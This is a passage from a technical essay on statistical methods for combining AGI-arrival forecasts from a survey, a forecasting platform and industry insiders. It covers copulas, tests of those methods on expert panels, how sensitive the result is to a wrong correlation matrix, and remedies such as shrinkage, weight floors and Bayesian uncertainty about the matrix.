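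c ∝ exp(−½ × the sum over all i and j of bᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ + ½ × the sum over all i of uᵢ²)

The product of the bell curves is proportional to exp(−½ × the sum of uᵢ²), so multiplying it by the copula density cancels the second term in the copula's exponent. The result is Winkler's likelihood, because bᵢⱼ/(σᵢσⱼ) is the matching entry of the inverse of the error covariance matrix.

The copula approach still differs in practice because the user takes the spreads from the published forecasts and chooses only the correlations. A regulator who thinks platform forecasters are overconfident therefore has to widen their distribution before applying the copula.

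### One number for every pair, or one for each

Jouini and Clemen concentrate on Frank's copula, which describes dependence with a single number, θ. For two sources its density is:

c(u, v) = θ(1 − e^(−θ)) e^(−θ(u + v)) / [(1 − e^(−θ)) − (1 − e^(−θu))(1 − e^(−θv))]²

The errors are unrelated when θ is close to zero, and tend to go in the same direction when it is positive. To choose θ, Jouini and Clemen suggest asking somebody who knows the experts how likely it is that two experts' errors both rise or both fall from one quantity to another, when each expert gives a median for both quantities. Doubling this probability and subtracting 1 gives Kendall's tau, a measure of dependence that is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always rise and fall together. The table converts some answers into Frank's θ and into the correlation that a normal copula would need.

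| Probability that the errors move the same way | Kendall's tau | Frank's θ | Normal copula's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 0.33 | 3.3 | 0.50 |
| 3/4 | 0.50 | 5.7 | 0.71 |

For AGI, a regulator would have to imagine the same sources forecasting some other technology as well.

Frank's copula can produce two peaks even from two bell curves. For example, if two forecasts of 3 and 15 years each have a spread of 0.8 log years, and the tau between them is 0.55, the combined density over log years peaks near 2.6 and 17.5 years, slightly outside the two forecasts. Midway between the forecasts, at 6.7 years, the density is about two-thirds as high, whereas a normal copula would put a single peak there. Under Frank's copula, two sources this closely related are unlikely to make moderate errors in opposite directions, so it is more probable that one is nearly right and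 the other is far off.

With a tau of 0.33 there is only one peak again. With forecasts of 2 and 10, the combined distribution still peaks at 6 under Frank's copula, because the bell curves' thin tails outweigh everything else. To avoid this, the decision maker would have to give the two forecasts heavier tails, as Lindley did.

A bigger drawback for AGI forecasts is that the same θ applies to every pair when there are more than two sources. Replacing the three correlations in the close-pair matrix with their average, 0.47, moves the combined median in the normal model from 4.4 years to 3.9, because the model no longer treats the survey as more independent than the other sources.

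The normal copula avoids this. Clemen and Reilly (1999) describe how to use it to join distributions of any shape, with a correlation for each pair. They designed the method for people who have to judge the distributions and correlations themselves. As Mitchell notes, they intended it for modeling several variables rather than several forecasts of one, but the mathematics is the same.

Each extra parameter in a copula is another number to guess, though. Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014), in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, asked 14 researchers and graduate students to estimate how strongly power station emissions and air pollution were related in two models. Even after a workshop on the data, their estimates of the correlations were off by 0.23 to 0.49 on average, depending on the model and the style of question. People who were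 good at stating their uncertainty about a quantity were not necessarily good at judging dependence. A platform's record of forecasting dates is therefore weak evidence of whether its forecasters could estimate how their errors relate to anyone else's.

### Two AGI forecasts with long tails

To show how the shapes of the distributions matter, this example uses the survey and the insiders with a correlation of 0.4, the middle of the range that seemed plausible for them. Their medians stay at 16 and 2.5 years, but the late side of each distribution is now 1.5 times as wide as the early side. The survey's spread is 1.0 log years before its median and 1.5 after it, and the insiders' is 0.7 before and 1.05 after. Half of each source's probability still lies on each side of its median. The probability density therefore jumps at the median, which is crude but keeps the calculation simple.

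| Shape of both forecasts | Median, correlation 0 | Chance of more than 16 years | Median, correlation 0.4 | Chance of more than 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curves with spreads of 1.0 and 0.7 | 4.6 years | 1.5% | 3.8 years | 1.5% |
| Bell curves a quarter wider on both sides | 4.6 years | 4% | 3.8 years | 4% |
| Late side half as wide again | 6.2 years | 8% | 5.9 years | 10% |

Widening both bell curves evenly doesn't change the combined median, as in the normal model, but widening only their late sides moves it by about two years. Most of the combined probability lies between the two medians, where the late side of the insiders' distribution overlaps the early side of the survey's. The insiders' late side is now wider than the survey's early side, so the combined median moves towards the survey's. Here the shape of the tails affects the median more than whether the correlation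 is 0 or 0.4.

The table uses densities per log year. With densities per ordinary year, the same formula would lower the bell curves' median at a correlation of 0.4 from 3.8 years to 2.4. The scale matters because the formula assumes that a source's error has the same distribution whatever the true date is, which is harder to believe in ordinary years. Save tested this assumption on 47 studies of expert judgement. The test rejected it in 85% of the studies when errors were measured as plain differences, and in 43% when they were measured relative to the size of the quantity. Log years are closer to the relative measure, so they are the safer scale, though the assumption may still fail.

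Because the method multiplies the sources' densities, any one source can also rule out a date by giving it zero density. In the skewed example with a correlation of 0.4, the survey gives a 68% chance that AGI arrives after 2036, the insiders give 9%, and the combined distribution gives 27%. If the insiders instead round their 9% down to zero and end their distribution at 2036, the combined density after that year is zero too, whatever the survey's forecast is and however the errors are related. An equal-weight linear pool would still give a 34% chance of arrival after 2036.

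Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, encountered this when they applied Jouini and Clemen's method to real panels. They compare the method to a geometric mean and note that Jouini and Clemen advise the decision maker to be very careful with the tails.

Experts in these studies usually state three points on their distribution, and the analyst decides how far it extends beyond them. Save extends the full range of all the experts' answers by 10% at each end and uses that range for every expert. If a regulator did the same for AGI, the insiders' distribution would extend as far as the survey's.

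Another remedy is to allow for the possibility that the insiders are wrong, by putting 95% of the weight on their distribution and 5% on a broad one shaped like the survey's. If the errors are unrelated, the combined chance of arrival after 2036 is 8%, compared with zero without the remedy and 25% before the insiders cut off their tail. The 5% is a judgement, but so is omitting the broad distribution, which gives it a weight of 0%.

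### Surprises that catch everyone

Frank's copula and the normal copula both make extreme errors nearly unrelated. If a normal copula joins two sources with a correlation of 0.5, and AGI arrives after the first source's 95% point, the chance that it also arrives after the second source's 95% point is about 24%. That chance falls to 13% for the 99% points and 5% for the 99.9% points. This may be the wrong pattern for AGI, because a long international pause could delay it past everyone's 99% point at once.

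Mitchell describes two copulas without this weakness. The t copula keeps extreme errors related, and can do so even when the correlation is zero. The Joe–Clayton copula has a separate parameter for each end of the distribution, so surprises can be more strongly related in one direction than in the other. Mitchell found this pattern in UK inflation forecasts from the Bank of England and a simple benchmark based on average inflation. Both made large errors in the same direction in the recession of 2008–9. The fitted Joe–Clayton copula gave a dependence of 0.76 for surprises on the low side and 0.15 on the high side.

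Vine copulas allow even more detail, by building the joint copula out of pairs. For the three AGI sources, a vine could have the form:

c(survey, platform, insiders) = c₁(survey, platform) × c₂(platform, insiders) × c₃(survey, insiders, given the platform)

Each pair can have a different type of copula. For example, the platform and the insiders could share late surprises while the survey and the platform have a normal copula. If all three are normal copulas, the vine is the same as the ordinary normal copula. With the close-pair matrix, the third copula would have a correlation of 0.10, so the survey and the insiders have little more in common once the platform's error is known. Because the third correlation is conditional on the platform, any three values between −1 and 1 can be combined, whereas some combinations are impossible in an ordinary correlation matrix.

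### Tests on expert panels

Kallen and Cooke looked for dependence among the experts in 28 panels assembled by Delft University of Technology, on subjects from radioactive fallout to office rents. For each test question with a known answer, they recorded whether each expert's median was above or below the truth. They then checked whether the experts in a panel tended to err on the same side. They rejected independence in 12 of the 26 panels they could test, which they thought was weaker evidence of dependence than many would have expected.

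The number of questions explains much of this. They rejected independence in nine of the ten panels with at least 20 test questions, and in three of the 16 with fewer. In the dispersion panel, eight experts answered 23 questions about how released material spreads. All eight experts' medians were too low on eight questions and too high on two.

They then applied Frank's copula to that panel, where the average correlation was 0.55, and to five investment managers forecasting Dutch office rents, where it was 0.32. They scored the results on calibration and information, as Cooke's Classical model does. Morales-Nápoles and colleagues explain that calibration runs from 0 to 1, and that a low score means the true answers fit the stated distributions badly. Information measures how narrow the distributions are. Cooke's model usually gives no weight to an expert whose calibration is below 0.05.

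| Combination | Dispersion: calibration | Dispersion: information | Rents: calibration | Rents: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's copula | 0.0001 | 2.53 | 0.02 | 1.38 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Cooke's performance weights | 0.36 | 1.24 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Best single expert | 0.13 | 1.28 | 0.33 | 0.86 |

On both panels, the copula gave the narrowest distributions and the worst calibration. Kallen and Cooke attribute part of this to using one dependence parameter for all pairs of experts, even though the correlations on the dispersion panel ranged from 0.23 to 0.76. They expected a normal copula to do better but did not try one.

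Another likely cause is bias. Every expert on the dispersion panel gave medians that were too low more often than too high. Jouini and Clemen's formula uses each published distribution without correcting it, so a copula can represent the experts' tendency to err together but not their tendency to guess too low. The test also covered only two panels, which were chosen as illustrations.

Save's test is much larger, covering 548 test questions from 47 studies from 2006 to 2019. For each question, Save fitted the copulas to the other questions in the same study, then checked whether each fitted copula made the experts' errors on that question more or less probable than independence did.

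| Copula | Better than independence | Worse than independence |
|---|---|---|
| Frank's | 44% | 56% |
| Vine | 35% | 49% |
| Normal, linking only the most closely related experts | 39% | 24% |

Vine and Frank copulas did worse than assuming independence more often than they did better. Save interprets this as overfitting. The studies average about 12 test questions and nine or ten experts. Nine experts make 36 pairs, so there are about three times as many correlations to estimate as questions to estimate them from. The normal copula did better after Save restricted it to strongly related experts and pulled its correlations towards zero. Even so, in the full method, assuming independence gave combined distributions about as good as the normal copula did.

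Save also tested Jouini and Clemen's method with a fitted θ. The method's miscalibration score was 0.079, where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.047 for the plain product of densities and 0.028 for the equal-weight average. Save describes the method's distributions as too wide, whereas on the Delft panels they were too narrow. The difference may be because θ was chosen differently in the two tests.

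Copulas have done better with long records. In Mitchell's simulations, two calibrated forecasters each missed part of the relevant information, and 150 past forecasts were available. When the correlation between their errors was 0.67, the equal-weight linear pool was statistically significantly worse than the ideal forecast in 58% of simulations, compared with 12% for the normal copula, 7% for Frank's and 3% for the Joe–Clayton copula. On UK inflation one year ahead, the Joe–Clayton copula beat the better of the two individual forecasts, but the normal, t and Frank's copulas did not. Mitchell fitted and tested the copulas on the same data.

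No such record exists for AGI, and a vine would also require judging which type of copula suits each pair. Save attributes the gains of the full method mainly to correcting each expert's bias and overconfidence. A regulator with limited time would therefore probably do better to spend it on the insiders' likely bias and the length of their right tail than on choosing between copulas.

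## What happens when the correlation matrix is wrong?

A regulator who chooses three correlations by judgement will get at least some of them wrong. A wrong matrix can give poor weights, which make the combined median less accurate. It can also give the wrong spread, which makes the regulator too sure or not sure enough of the date. Either error can occur with little of the other.

### The true spread under the wrong weights

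Let A be the matrix that the regulator assumes and S the true one. The regulator works out the weights from A, but the errors behave according to S:

claimed variance = 1 / (the sum of all the entries of the inverse of A)

true variance = the sum over all i and j of wᵢwⱼSᵢⱼ

The two are equal if A is right. When every pair of errors has the same true correlation ρ, the second formula becomes easier to use. Write vᵢ for source i's weight times the standard deviation of its error:

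true variance = (1 − ρ)(v₁² + … + vₙ²) + ρ(v₁ + … + vₙ)²

Suppose the regulator assumes that the survey, the platform and the insiders err independently, when every correlation is really 0.6. The weights are 0.22, 0.34 and 0.44, so the v's are 0.217, 0.272 and 0.310. Their squares add up to 0.217, and the square of their sum is 0.639. The true variance is 0.4 × 0.217 + 0.6 × 0.639 = 0.470, and the standard deviation of the combined error is 0.69 log years. (These AGI figures, and the ones below, are illustrative.)

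With the right matrix, the regulator would have had a spread of 0.66, so the weights are nearly as good as they could be. The problem is that the model gives a spread of 0.47, which is too small. The regulator's 80% interval runs from 2.8 to 9.2 years and would contain the true date only about 62% of the time. A calibrated 80% interval around the same median would run from 2.1 to 12.1 years.

Now suppose the regulator assumes every correlation is 0.8 when it is really 0.3. The weights are −0.30, 0.34 and 0.96, and the combined error has a standard deviation of 0.75. The best possible is 0.58, and the insiders' forecast alone has 0.70. But the claimed standard deviation of 0.67 is close to the actual 0.75, and the 80% interval would contain the true date about 75% of the time.

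The table gives the real standard deviation of the combined error for other mistakes in the matrix. The last row gives each source a weight of one third, which needs no matrix.

| Assumed correlation | Claimed spread | True correlation 0 | True correlation 0.3 | True correlation 0.6 | True correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
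| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Equal weights | None | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

Assuming a correlation of 0.6 is fairly safe here. If the true correlation is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, the error is within 4% of the lowest possible, and the claimed spread is never much too small.

### Why the two mistakes cost such different amounts

The best weights have a useful property, which is that the combined error has the same covariance with every source's error. Moving a little weight from one source to another therefore does almost no harm at first, and the harm grows with the square of the amount moved:

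true variance = best variance + the variance of (the combined error under the regulator's weights − the combined error under the best weights)

In the example, if every pair of sources has the same correlation, the platform's weight stays at about a third whatever that correlation is. Getting the correlation wrong therefore only moves weight between the survey and the insiders. The extra variance is the square of the misplaced weight times the variance of the difference between those two sources' errors.

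Assuming independence when the correlation is actually 0.6 misplaces 0.22 of the weight. The gap between the survey's and the insiders' errors has a variance of 0.65, so the extra variance in the combined forecast is about 0.03. Assuming a correlation of 0.8 when it is actually 0.3 misplaces 0.45 of the weight, and the gap has a variance of 1.07, so the extra variance is about 0.22, seven times as much. More weight is misplaced in the second case because weights change faster at high correlations. When two errors are closely related, it matters less which source gets the weight, because both are wrong by similar amounts.

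The spread works the other way, because only someone who assumes too little correlation counts shared evidence twice.

Wrong standard deviations can make the combined forecast both less accurate and overconfident. Suppose the regulator is right that every correlation is 0.6, but the insiders' error has a standard deviation of 1.2, not 0.7. The insiders still get two-thirds of the weight. The combined error then has a standard deviation of 0.98, although the regulator claims 0.66, and the 80% interval would contain the true date about 61% of the time. The best weights would have given 0.78, and equal weights 0.86. If the figure of 0.7 had been right, equal weights would have given 0.72 instead of 0.66, which seems a small loss of accuracy in return for protection against misjudging who is most accurate.

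### Weights estimated from past errors

Economists who combine forecasts usually estimate the correlation matrix from past forecast errors instead of guessing it. Their matrices are wrong too, because estimates from short records are noisy.

In *Unstable Weights in the Combination of Forecasts* (1986), Kang ran simulations and also combined four well-known forecasters' predictions of American national output. The estimated weights were so unstable that the combined forecast often did no better than some of the individual forecasts or their simple average. Kang concluded that the simple average was the best method in practice.

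Winkler and Clemen (1992), in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, graphed how the weights respond to small changes in the inputs and derived the distribution of weights estimated from a sample of errors. They started with two forecasts and extended the analysis to more by treating a large combination as a series of combinations of two. They regard this sensitivity as an important reason why weights based on accuracy and dependence tend to do poorly.

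In the extreme case where two sources' errors have a correlation of 1, the first source's weight is 1/(1 − σ₁/σ₂). This weight is 20 when σ₁ is 5% smaller than σ₂ and −20 when σ₁ is 5% larger. No real record of forecasts is long enough to distinguish these two cases reliably.

Radchenko and colleagues use earlier work to show what an unstable weight costs. If a forecaster estimates the weight on one of two forecasts, and the estimate is unrelated to the forecasts themselves, then:

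true variance = the variance with the weight fixed at its average + (the variance of the weight) × (the variance of the gap between the forecasts)

When the forecaster estimates the weights by regression, the variance of each weight is proportional to 1/(T(1 − ρ²)), where T is the number of past forecasts and ρ is the correlation between the two forecasts. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 makes the variance nearly eight times as large. High correlations also produce negative weights, so negative weights appear mostly when their estimated sizes are least reliable.

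Winkler's formula is optimal only if the decision maker knows the variances and covariances. Schmittlein, Kim and Morrison (1990), in *Operational Adjustments to Theoretically Optimal Rules*, worked out how the best rule for two forecasts changes when the decision maker has to estimate these from past forecasts. They also proposed a rule of thumb for any number of forecasters, which did well in simulations. According to Clemen's review, their method chooses which of several models to estimate using Akaike's information criterion, a score that improves as a model fits the data better and worsens with each extra parameter. The method therefore chooses a full covariance matrix only if the better fit outweighs the penalty for the extra parameters, which is less likely with a short record.

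### Should negative weights stay?

Radchenko and colleagues tested whether negative weights are worth keeping by trying different floors on the weights. In one simulation, repeated a million times, the best weight on one of two forecasts was −0.29, and a forecaster had to estimate it from 30 observations. With a floor of zero, the estimate was almost always zero, which was 0.29 too high. A floor of −0.26 worked best, with an average squared error only 1.4% larger than if the forecaster had known the best weight. In most of the settings they simulated, a floor of zero was worse than no floor.

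The results were different with real forecasts, which came from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. In that survey, about 100 people predict inflation, economic growth and unemployment. The results without a floor were mostly terrible, and the estimated weights ran from −30 to 25 for growth two years ahead. This was despite the apparent advantage of a combination that can go outside the range of the forecasts, since actual growth fell outside that range more than 80% of the time between late 1999 and mid-2018. The table gives the average squared error over the last 16 quarters, divided by that of the simple average, so a number below 1 means a smaller error than the simple average's.

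| Rule | Inflation, 1 year | Inflation, 2 years | Growth, 1 year | Growth, 2 years | Unemployment, 1 year | Unemployment, 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on the weights | 8.96 | 3.81 | 0.87 | 5.34 | 1.07 | 4.63 |
| No negative weights | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Limit on total size, set from past data | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.87 |

The last rule caps the sum of the weights' absolute values, which allows some negative weights but not huge ones. It clearly helped with unemployment, and elsewhere it did about as well as forbidding negative weights. The inflation gains over the simple average were not statistically significant, and 16 quarters is a short test. Radchenko and colleagues recommend choosing the limit from past performance, which a regulator can't do with AGI forecasts. Of the rules in the table, only the ban on negative weights can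 be used without a track record, as long as the regulator supplies the matrix.

### The record against simple averages

The simple average has beaten the full normal model often enough to justify caution. In a 1974 comparison described in Clemen's review, Newbold and Granger found that weights based on estimated correlations performed poorly and concluded that forecasters should ignore the correlations. In a later competition, forecasters applied many methods to 1,001 economic time series. The organisers also combined the methods' forecasts in two ways, and the simple average did better.

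Clemen and Winkler found the same with forecasts of American output. Assuming independence reduced the normal model's average absolute error by 9.2%, as much as the simple average did, even though the errors were highly correlated. Giving all the weight to whichever of the four econometric models had done best the previous quarter reduced the error by 6.4%, and giving it all to whichever had done worst reduced it by 6.1%. Both rules did better than the estimated weights.

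The result was the same for precipitation forecasts, even with far more data. According to Clemen's review, he and Winkler converted forecasters' probabilities of precipitation into log odds, assumed normally distributed errors, and combined the log odds using a large set of past forecasts. These models did poorly compared with simple averages.

Estimated weights do sometimes beat the simple average, as they did for two of the five methods tested in *The Combination of Forecasts* (Winkler and Makridakis, 1983). But Clemen reads these results as confirming that it is usually better to ignore correlations when setting the weights. So estimating each forecast's accuracy may be worthwhile even when estimating correlations isn't. In a simulation by Bunn and Topping, also in Clemen's review, assuming independence improved a combination of two forecasts when there were fewer than 30 past observations,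 the correlation was positive and the variances were roughly equal.

Clemen listed the success of the simple average as an open question in 1989. *On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) gives a good answer: even the best weights are usually only slightly more accurate than equal ones. The paper uses forecasts of American economic growth from 1968 to 2019, from 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had predicted more than 40 of the same periods. On periods not used to estimate the weights, the simple average beat the estimated weights in about half of the groups. The forecasters' errors had similar variances and positive correlations, and under those conditions equal weights are rarely far from the best ones.

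They also compare the gain from perfect weights with the error added by estimating them. With m forecasts and T past observations, estimating the weights raises the expected squared error by a proportion of about (m − 1)/T, even in the most favourable case. For seven forecasts and 100 observations, that is 6%. When they drew correlation matrices at random, with equal variances, no negative correlations and no negative weights, the gain from perfect weights was usually below 5%.

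For the three AGI sources, if every correlation is 0.6, equal weights give an error variance of 0.511, which is 17% higher than the 0.438 from the best weights. Estimating the weights from T past errors per source raises the variance by a fraction 2/T, so estimated weights would beat equal weights only if T exceeded 12. The regulator can't estimate the weights this way, because it would need the errors of all three sources on more than 12 past arrivals of AGI.

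The tests that favour ignoring correlations score how close the combined forecast came to the outcome, but not its stated spread. They therefore support the part of the table above where assuming independence does little harm, but provide no evidence about the part where it makes an 80% interval cover the outcome only 62% of the time. A regulator could reasonably follow Newbold and Granger's advice to ignore correlations when estimating the median, but not when estimating the spread. The tests on expert panels did score the distributions, but they favoured the equal-weight average, which is much wider than the normal model with independent errors.

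### Why AGI is harder

The economists' matrices were unstable, but each new quarter improved them. AGI arrives once, and by then nobody needs the matrix.

Suppose a regulator uses resolved AI questions as a substitute for AGI questions and measures a correlation of 0.6 between two sources' errors. If the errors are normally distributed and independent across questions, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval for the true correlation. With four questions, the number on which the Forecasting Research Institute could compare superforecasters with experts on AI, the interval runs from −0.85 to 0.99. With 20 questions it runs from 0.21 to 0.82, which is no better than the ranges a person could choose by thinking about the causes of the correlation. Applying either interval to AGI forecasts also assumes that errors about benchmark scores behave like errors about AGI.

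One advantage of a matrix chosen by judgement is that it doesn't jump when a new data point arrives. But its errors don't shrink over time either, and if the regulator got the numbers from colleagues who share their views, asking more colleagues won't help much.

It may be easier to judge the weights than the matrix. Clemen's review describes a study of advertising sales forecasts by executives at *Time* magazine. Weights based on the chief executive's opinion of each forecaster's precision beat the simple average, but weights based on rank in the organisation didn't. Gupta and Wilton (1987), in *Combination of Forecasts: An Extension*, proposed a method for people with few past observations, and it was robust in their simulations. Clemen explains that the user compares the forecasts in pairs and gives the odds that one will do better than the other.

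For example, a regulator might give odds of 3 to 2 that the insiders' date will be closer than the platform's, and 2 to 1 that the platform's will be closer than the survey's. Weights in the same ratios are 0.50 for the insiders, 0.33 for the platform and 0.17 for the survey, and the combined median is 4.6 years. These weights are close to the normal model's when every correlation is 0.3, so they would do little harm if the true correlations were 0.6. But these odds don't give the spread of the combined forecast, so the regulator still needs a view about the shared errors.

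### Trying a range of matrices

Clemen suggests a sensitivity analysis before combining forecasts, to see whether the decision changes with the forecast used. We can do the same with correlation matrices. The table uses the midpoint of each correlation range that seemed plausible earlier, then every combination of the endpoints.

| Survey and platform | Platform and insiders | Survey and insiders | Weights (survey, platform, insiders) | Median | Spread |
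|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.15, 0.24, 0.60 | 4.1 years | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.20, 0.28, 0.52 | 4.7 years | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.16, 0.23, 0.61 | 4.1 years | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.06, 0.38, 0.56 | 3.9 years | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.29, 0.00, 0.71 | 4.3 years | 0.62 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.22, 0.52, 0.70 | 2.6 years | 0.61 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.90, −1.59, 1.69 | 3.3 years | 0.49 |
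| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.17, 0.28, 0.56 | 4.3 years | 0.68 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.07, 0.12, 0.80 | 3.2 years | 0.69 |

Across the matrices in the table, the median ranges from 2.6 to 4.7 years, and the probability of AGI by the end of 2029 ranges from 23% to 58%. A regulator who would act on a 20% chance would make the same decision under every matrix, and one who would act only on a 50% chance would decide differently in just one row. The standard deviations are the same in every row, so the real uncertainty about the median is larger than this range.

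One row has absurd weights because its three correlations, though each looked reasonable, are only just consistent with each other. If the regulator used those weights and the correlations in the middle row were the true ones, the combined error would have a standard deviation of 1.31, nearly twice that of the insiders alone. The regulator would claim a standard deviation of 0.49, and its 80% interval would contain the true date about 37% of the time.

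### Shrinking towards equal correlations

A simple repair is to move the assumed matrix part of the way towards a duller one, S₀, in which every pair has the same correlation:

S* = λS₀ + (1 − λ)A, with λ between 0 and 1

In the row with the absurd weights, the three correlations average 0.57. Moving each one halfway to that average (λ = 0.5), with the standard deviations unchanged, turns 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.63, 0.68 and 0.38. The weights become 0.19, 0.11 and 0.70, the median moves from 3.3 to 3.9 years, and the spread widens from 0.49 to 0.66. If the middle row is correct, the real error is 0.65, almost the lowest possible.

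Clemen and Winkler's Bayesian model applied this shrinkage to real forecasts. It treated the dull matrix as worth α past observations and averaged its inverse with that of the estimated matrix, weighting them by α and the number of real observations. Their dull matrix also had equal variances, so a larger α moved the forecast weights towards equality. For output one quarter ahead, before adjusting for inflation, the normal model's average error was 4.23 percentage points. It fell to 3.92 with α = 4, 3.68 with α = 20 and 3.57 with α = 100, compared with 3.55 for the simple average. The error fell with each increase in α, which suggests that the estimated matrix contained little useful information.

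There is no data on the errors of AGI forecasts, so the choice of λ is also a judgement. Setting λ to 0.5 is defensible when the regulator can't say why one pair of forecasts should be more correlated than another.

### Ruling out negative weights

The regulator can instead choose the weights that make the claimed variance as small as possible while no weight falls below a floor of −c:

minimise the sum over all i and j of wᵢwⱼAᵢⱼ, with the weights adding up to 1 and every wᵢ ≥ −c

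Setting c to zero forbids negative weights. Radchenko and colleagues give an example with three forecasts whose variances are 1, 3 and 5 and whose correlations are all 0.9. The unrestricted weights are 1.6, −0.2 and −0.4. A floor of −0.1 changes them to 1.2, −0.1 and −0.1.

If we assume every correlation between the AGI sources is 0.8, putting a floor of zero on the weights drops the survey and moves the median a year later. The floor raises the error only from 0.67 to 0.69 if the correlations are 0.8, and reduces it from 0.75 to 0.63 if they are actually 0.3. Because the possible reduction is much larger than the possible increase, I expect most people would choose the floor, even if they believe the argument for negative weights.

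The floor doesn't protect the spread. A regulator who assumes independence has no negative weights to remove and will still claim 0.47.

### Admitting uncertainty about the matrix

Winkler's 1981 paper deals with the spread by letting the decision maker be unsure of the matrix. The decision maker puts a prior on it, using the inverted Wishart distribution, which is a standard probability distribution over covariance matrices. Suppose this prior is worth n past errors from each source. Working through Bayes' theorem then gives a Student t-distribution for the log wait, with n degrees of freedom. Its centre, μ, is the same as before, and its width, s, satisfies:

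s² = V(1 + Q/n)

Q = the sum over all i and j of aᵢⱼ(xᵢ − μ)(xⱼ − μ)

Here V is the variance under the normal model, and the aᵢⱼ are the entries of the inverse of the assumed matrix. Q measures how much the sources disagree relative to what would be expected under that matrix. For three sources, Q averages 2 if the matrix is right. Unlike the plain normal model, this version gives a less certain result when the forecasts are far apart, because wide disagreement suggests that the matrix may be wrong.

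With the middle matrix from the table, V is 0.42 and Q is 4.0, so the sources disagree about twice as much as the matrix implies. If the regulator's knowledge of the matrix is equivalent to data on ten past errors, s² is 0.42 × 1.4 = 0.59, so s is 0.77 log years instead of 0.65.

| What the regulator's knowledge of the matrix is worth | Median | 10–90% range | Chance of more than 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
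| Certainty | 4.1 years | 1.8 to 9.5 years | 2% |
| 30 past errors | 4.1 years | 1.7 to 10.2 years | 3% |
| 10 past errors | 4.1 years | 1.4 to 11.8 years | 5% |
| 5 past errors | 4.1 years | 1.1 to 14.9 years | 9% |

For AGI, even ten seems high, because forecasts on the few resolved AI questions mostly erred for the same reason. With five, the probability that AGI takes longer than the survey's median is more than four times what the normal model gives.

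However, this remedy doesn't change the median, which a wrong matrix can shift by years. It also uses one number, n, for confidence in the whole matrix. A regulator who is fairly sure how the survey and the platform are related, but has little idea about the insiders' correlations, can't express that with n and has to vary the insiders' rows by hand.
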